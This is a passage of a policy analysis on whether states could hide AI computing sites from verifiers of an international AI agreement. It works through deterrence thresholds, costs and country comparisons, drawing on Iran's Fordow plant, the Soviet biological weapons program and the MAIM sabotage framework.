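| **Chance of discovery that deters the state** | **48%** | **12%** |
| The same, if the program costs twice as much | 46% | 9% |
| The same, if the loss is twice as large | 24% | 6% |
| The same, if the gain is half as large | 23% | 4.5% |

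Doubling the program's cost barely affects the great power, while doubling the loss or halving the gain cuts the threshold by about half. The program's cost alone would deter the great power only if it were 25 times as high, but it would deter the smaller state if it were five times as high.

A great power might even want to spend more on hiding. With $1 trillion at stake, lowering the chance of discovery by one percentage point is worth $10 billion, enough to dig 37 caverns for sites like the reference site.

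Having a smaller site and losing time affect deterrence more than the financial cost does, because they reduce the gain from hiding computing. If a two-year delay during a race cut that gain sixfold, in line with the site's relative size, a 6% chance of discovery would be enough to deter the great power. Under a freeze, the chance needed could stay near 48%.

The gain from cheating is also the hardest input to estimate, and the decision depends on how large the government believes it to be. Leaders who expect superintelligence to give them lasting military dominance may accept almost any risk of discovery. If they instead expect to lose control of it, they would see success as harmful and would not cheat even if hiding the computing cost nothing.

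### What a great power could spend

Epoch AI estimated what the United States could spend on a national AI project if it matched the peak years of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program. In those years, the programs used 0.4% and 0.8% of the country's economic output. The same shares would now be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Spending near the higher rate for three years, together with chips already in the country, would yield the 27 million H100e mentioned earlier, which would need about 7,400 MW of power.

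Epoch did not estimate the cost of hiding such a project. The reference site's cavern would cost $270 million, or 0.2% of one year's budget at the lower rate. Caverns for the whole 7,400 MW would cost about $13 billion, less than 2% of three years' spending at the higher rate.

A great power can afford to build far more secret computing than it could expect to keep hidden. The project would need about 148 sites of 50 MW each. If a verifier had a 5% chance of finding each one, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 1 in 2,000.

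### Four kinds of state

The next table compares two great powers with South Korea, as an example of a wealthy middle power, and North Korea, as an example of a poor but determined state. Apart from the figures, the entries are rough judgments.

| | United States | China | South Korea | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Most of the world's supply, but companies own them | 1.8–4.8 million H100e, and its own factories | Makes memory chips, imports most AI processors | Very few |
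| Heavy construction | Strong | Very strong | Strong | Long experience of military tunneling, poor equipment |
| Power engineering | Strong, with long waits for equipment | Very strong, with plentiful grid power | Strong | Weak |
| Territory | Large, with many suitable rivers | Large, with many suitable rivers | Small and crowded, with a long coast | Small, mountainous and closed to outsiders |
| Existing secret sites | Many | Many, including underground ones | Some military sites | Many tunnels |
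| Reference site in a cavern, as a share of yearly economic output | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.2% | More than 10% |

The United States has the most chips but would have the most trouble hiding them. A covert program would have to take chips from companies that report to investors, in a country with a free press and well-organized local opposition to data centers. China can divert chips from its own factories and control what officials and newspapers disclose, but its older chips need more power, which makes its sites easier to find.

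South Korea could pay for the reference site without much strain, but it would need to import the processors before tracking began under an agreement, and it has few remote places to put them. North Korea has tunnels and secrecy but lacks most of the other things a hidden site needs. It generates roughly 25 TWh of electricity a year, so the reference site would use about 5% of its supply.

Even North Korea could afford to break an agreement with a strict limit, such as 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100e would exceed that limit in 12 days and costs about $30 million at the reference site's prices.

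### Fordow

Past secret programs give some idea of how likely discovery is and what follows it. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain near Qom to enrich uranium, which means spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the isotope used in reactor fuel and bombs. Iran already had a declared enrichment plant at Natanz, which inspectors visited regularly.

In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. In *Summary of Report*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker conclude from the archive that construction at Fordow began as early as 2002. The site was part of a plan to build five nuclear weapons, and its designers expected it to make enough weapon-grade uranium for at least one or two bombs a year.

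Iran told inspectors that it began building the Fordow plant only after its atomic energy organization took over an existing shelter in the second half of 2007. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) cites commercial satellite images that show construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The American government puts the start in 2006, according to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant*.

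Western intelligence agencies found the site several years after the digging began. Iran wrote to the nuclear agency about it on 21 September 2009, four days before the American, French and British leaders revealed it publicly. When inspectors arrived in late October, they saw pipes, cables and mountings for about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges. This matched detailed design information that several governments had already given the agency. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011.

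Fordow had room for about a third as many centrifuges as Iran had installed at Natanz. According to a diplomat cited in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iranian officials said they had changed the number of machines in each group to fit the tunnel. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated that 3,000 centrifuges, at Iran's rate at the time, would take two years to produce enough uranium for one bomb.

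Iran continued the Fordow project after it was exposed. On their first visit, inspectors found workers stripping the pipes out of one hall. Some inspectors suspected that Iran was removing evidence of a weapons design, though others disagreed. The United Nations Security Council tightened its sanctions in 2010, partly because of Fordow, but Iran began enriching uranium there in December 2011.

The 2015 nuclear deal stopped enrichment at Fordow, but Iran resumed it in 2019, after the United States left the deal. In June 2025, American aircraft dropped twelve of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the plant. The head of the nuclear agency later said the attack had destroyed almost all the plant's sensitive equipment.

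Iran's secret came out about two years before the plant was due to open, but Iran kept the plant for almost sixteen more years. Albright and colleagues think Iran had probably planned to call the site civilian and let inspectors in if it was discovered. A state with a hidden AI site could try the same, and with more success, because its chips could switch to legal work within minutes.

The exposure also damaged trust in Iran's other declarations. The IAEA said that Iran's late disclosure made it less confident that no other hidden plants were under construction.

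### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union hid the scale of a much larger program for far longer. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. At about the same time, it started a new program to improve them through genetic engineering.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who wanted the state to invest in modern biology, and Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the existing program. A top-secret order in 1971 created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked civilian.

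Because the work was illegal, the government classified it more highly than its nuclear weapons. As cover, some institutes told the public that they did civilian research and told most of their staff that they worked on defenses against germ warfare. At Vector, a large virus institute, about 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance for the weapons work.

Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention after anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979. In October 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a program ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

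The deterrence formula helps explain why the Soviet Union took the risk. The convention had no inspections, so the chance of discovery was low. The loss from being discovered also turned out to be small. The American and British governments raised Pasechnik's evidence in private because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

The Soviet military also overestimated what it would gain. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued that the United States had only pretended to close its program in 1969. Good verification could weaken that motive in an AI agreement by showing each state that its rivals were complying. It would also make cheating riskier.

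### Where AI differs

A large AI site is easier to find than either of these programs because it is bigger and uses more power. Fordow's centrifuges would probably have drawn less than 1 MW, and a laboratory that grows bacteria can pass for a vaccine plant. The 150 MW reference site is more like the Soviet plutonium plants that American intelligence had found by 1965.

The resemblance weakens as the site gets smaller. A 1.5 MW cluster draws about as much power as a large hospital, and a verifier might need a defector like Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, to learn what was inside.

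AI chips also go out of date much faster than centrifuges or anthrax. A centrifuge that still runs does as much work in its tenth year as in its first, and anthrax stays as deadly. Seven years passed between the first digging at Fordow and its exposure. If chip prices kept falling at the recent rate, money spent on chips at the start of a seven-year period would buy a sixteenth as much computing as the same money spent at the end. A freeze on chip development would remove most of this disadvantage.

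Late detection is less effective against secret AI training than against secret uranium enrichment. An enrichment plant must run for months or years to supply an arsenal, so inspectors who find it late can still stop most of the production. But a finished AI model fits on a few storage drives, so if the verifier finds the site a week after training ends, the state may already have copied the model elsewhere.

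The historical cases are also a biased sample. Fordow and Biopreparat are well known because someone exposed them, and nobody can count the programs that remain secret. Even without that bias, two cases are too few to estimate a probability from.

### Great powers and smaller states

The argument that only great powers could hide enough computing to matter is persuasive if the worry is a rival's military advantage. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a covert Chinese program is 1.5 million H100e, far more than a small state could buy or power. The argument is less persuasive if the worry is any breach of a strict limit.

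An opposing argument is that great powers are the most likely to be caught, since rivals point most of their satellites and spies at them. The Soviet record supports this for large industrial plants but contradicts it for biological weapons. But great powers also have more territory for rivals to search and more innocent sites that look suspicious. Their size probably helps them hide small clusters more than large ones.

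A third view is that most smaller states would never have to weigh the cost of hiding, because they could not get the chips. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 factories are necessary for making AI chips, so a verifier could monitor production at those factories. Export controls that keep the chips in a few countries would also reduce the number of governments whose cooperation an agreement needs.

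This is probably the strongest of the three arguments, but it depends on when the tracking starts. A small state could fill a 15 MW site with 1.5% as many chips as smugglers probably brought into China through 2025, and it could buy them legally before signing. A great power could also supply chips to an ally and use the ally's territory, where fewer people might be looking.

### The threat of sabotage

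So far the calculation assumes that a state keeps its gain even if others discover the program, much as Iran kept Fordow. But rivals could try to wreck the program. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that any state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

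They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. attacks on many data centers at once, or threats against assets unrelated to AI.

If discovery always leads to successful sabotage, a state refrains when:

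expected gain × (1 − chance of discovery) < program cost + (chance of discovery × loss)

In the earlier example, the chance of discovery needed to deter the great power falls from 48% to 32%. For the smaller state, it falls only from 12% to 10%, because the other losses are already many times larger than its gain.

Sabotage alone is a weak deterrent. If rivals wrecked the program but imposed no other penalty, the great power would risk only the $20 billion it had spent, so it would cheat unless the chance of discovery was above 96%.

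Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect a project by burying it. They estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as building a standard data center and would raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site before it was finished.

These figures are much higher than the estimates for the reference site, which takes about 1.6 to 2.5 times as long to build in a cavern as in the open, mainly because they are for the world's largest supercomputer, buried deeply enough to survive missiles. A state that relies on secrecy can build a smaller site at a shallower depth.

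The threat of sabotage may also encourage hiding. A state would otherwise conceal a site mainly to avoid punishment, but under this threat concealment also protects the chips, because rivals cannot attack a site they have not found. Proponents of the threat hope it will instead persuade states to accept inspections, so that rivals do not attack ordinary data centers by mistake.

Davidson worries that under Plan A, the side keeping the agreement would choose not to attack. He was discussing declared data centers, but the worry applies to hidden ones too, because a cheater may count on that restraint. If the great power thought its rivals were only 50% likely to act on a discovery, its threshold would rise from 32% to 38%.

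An attack can also make later cheating harder to detect. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing campaign began that morning. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was.
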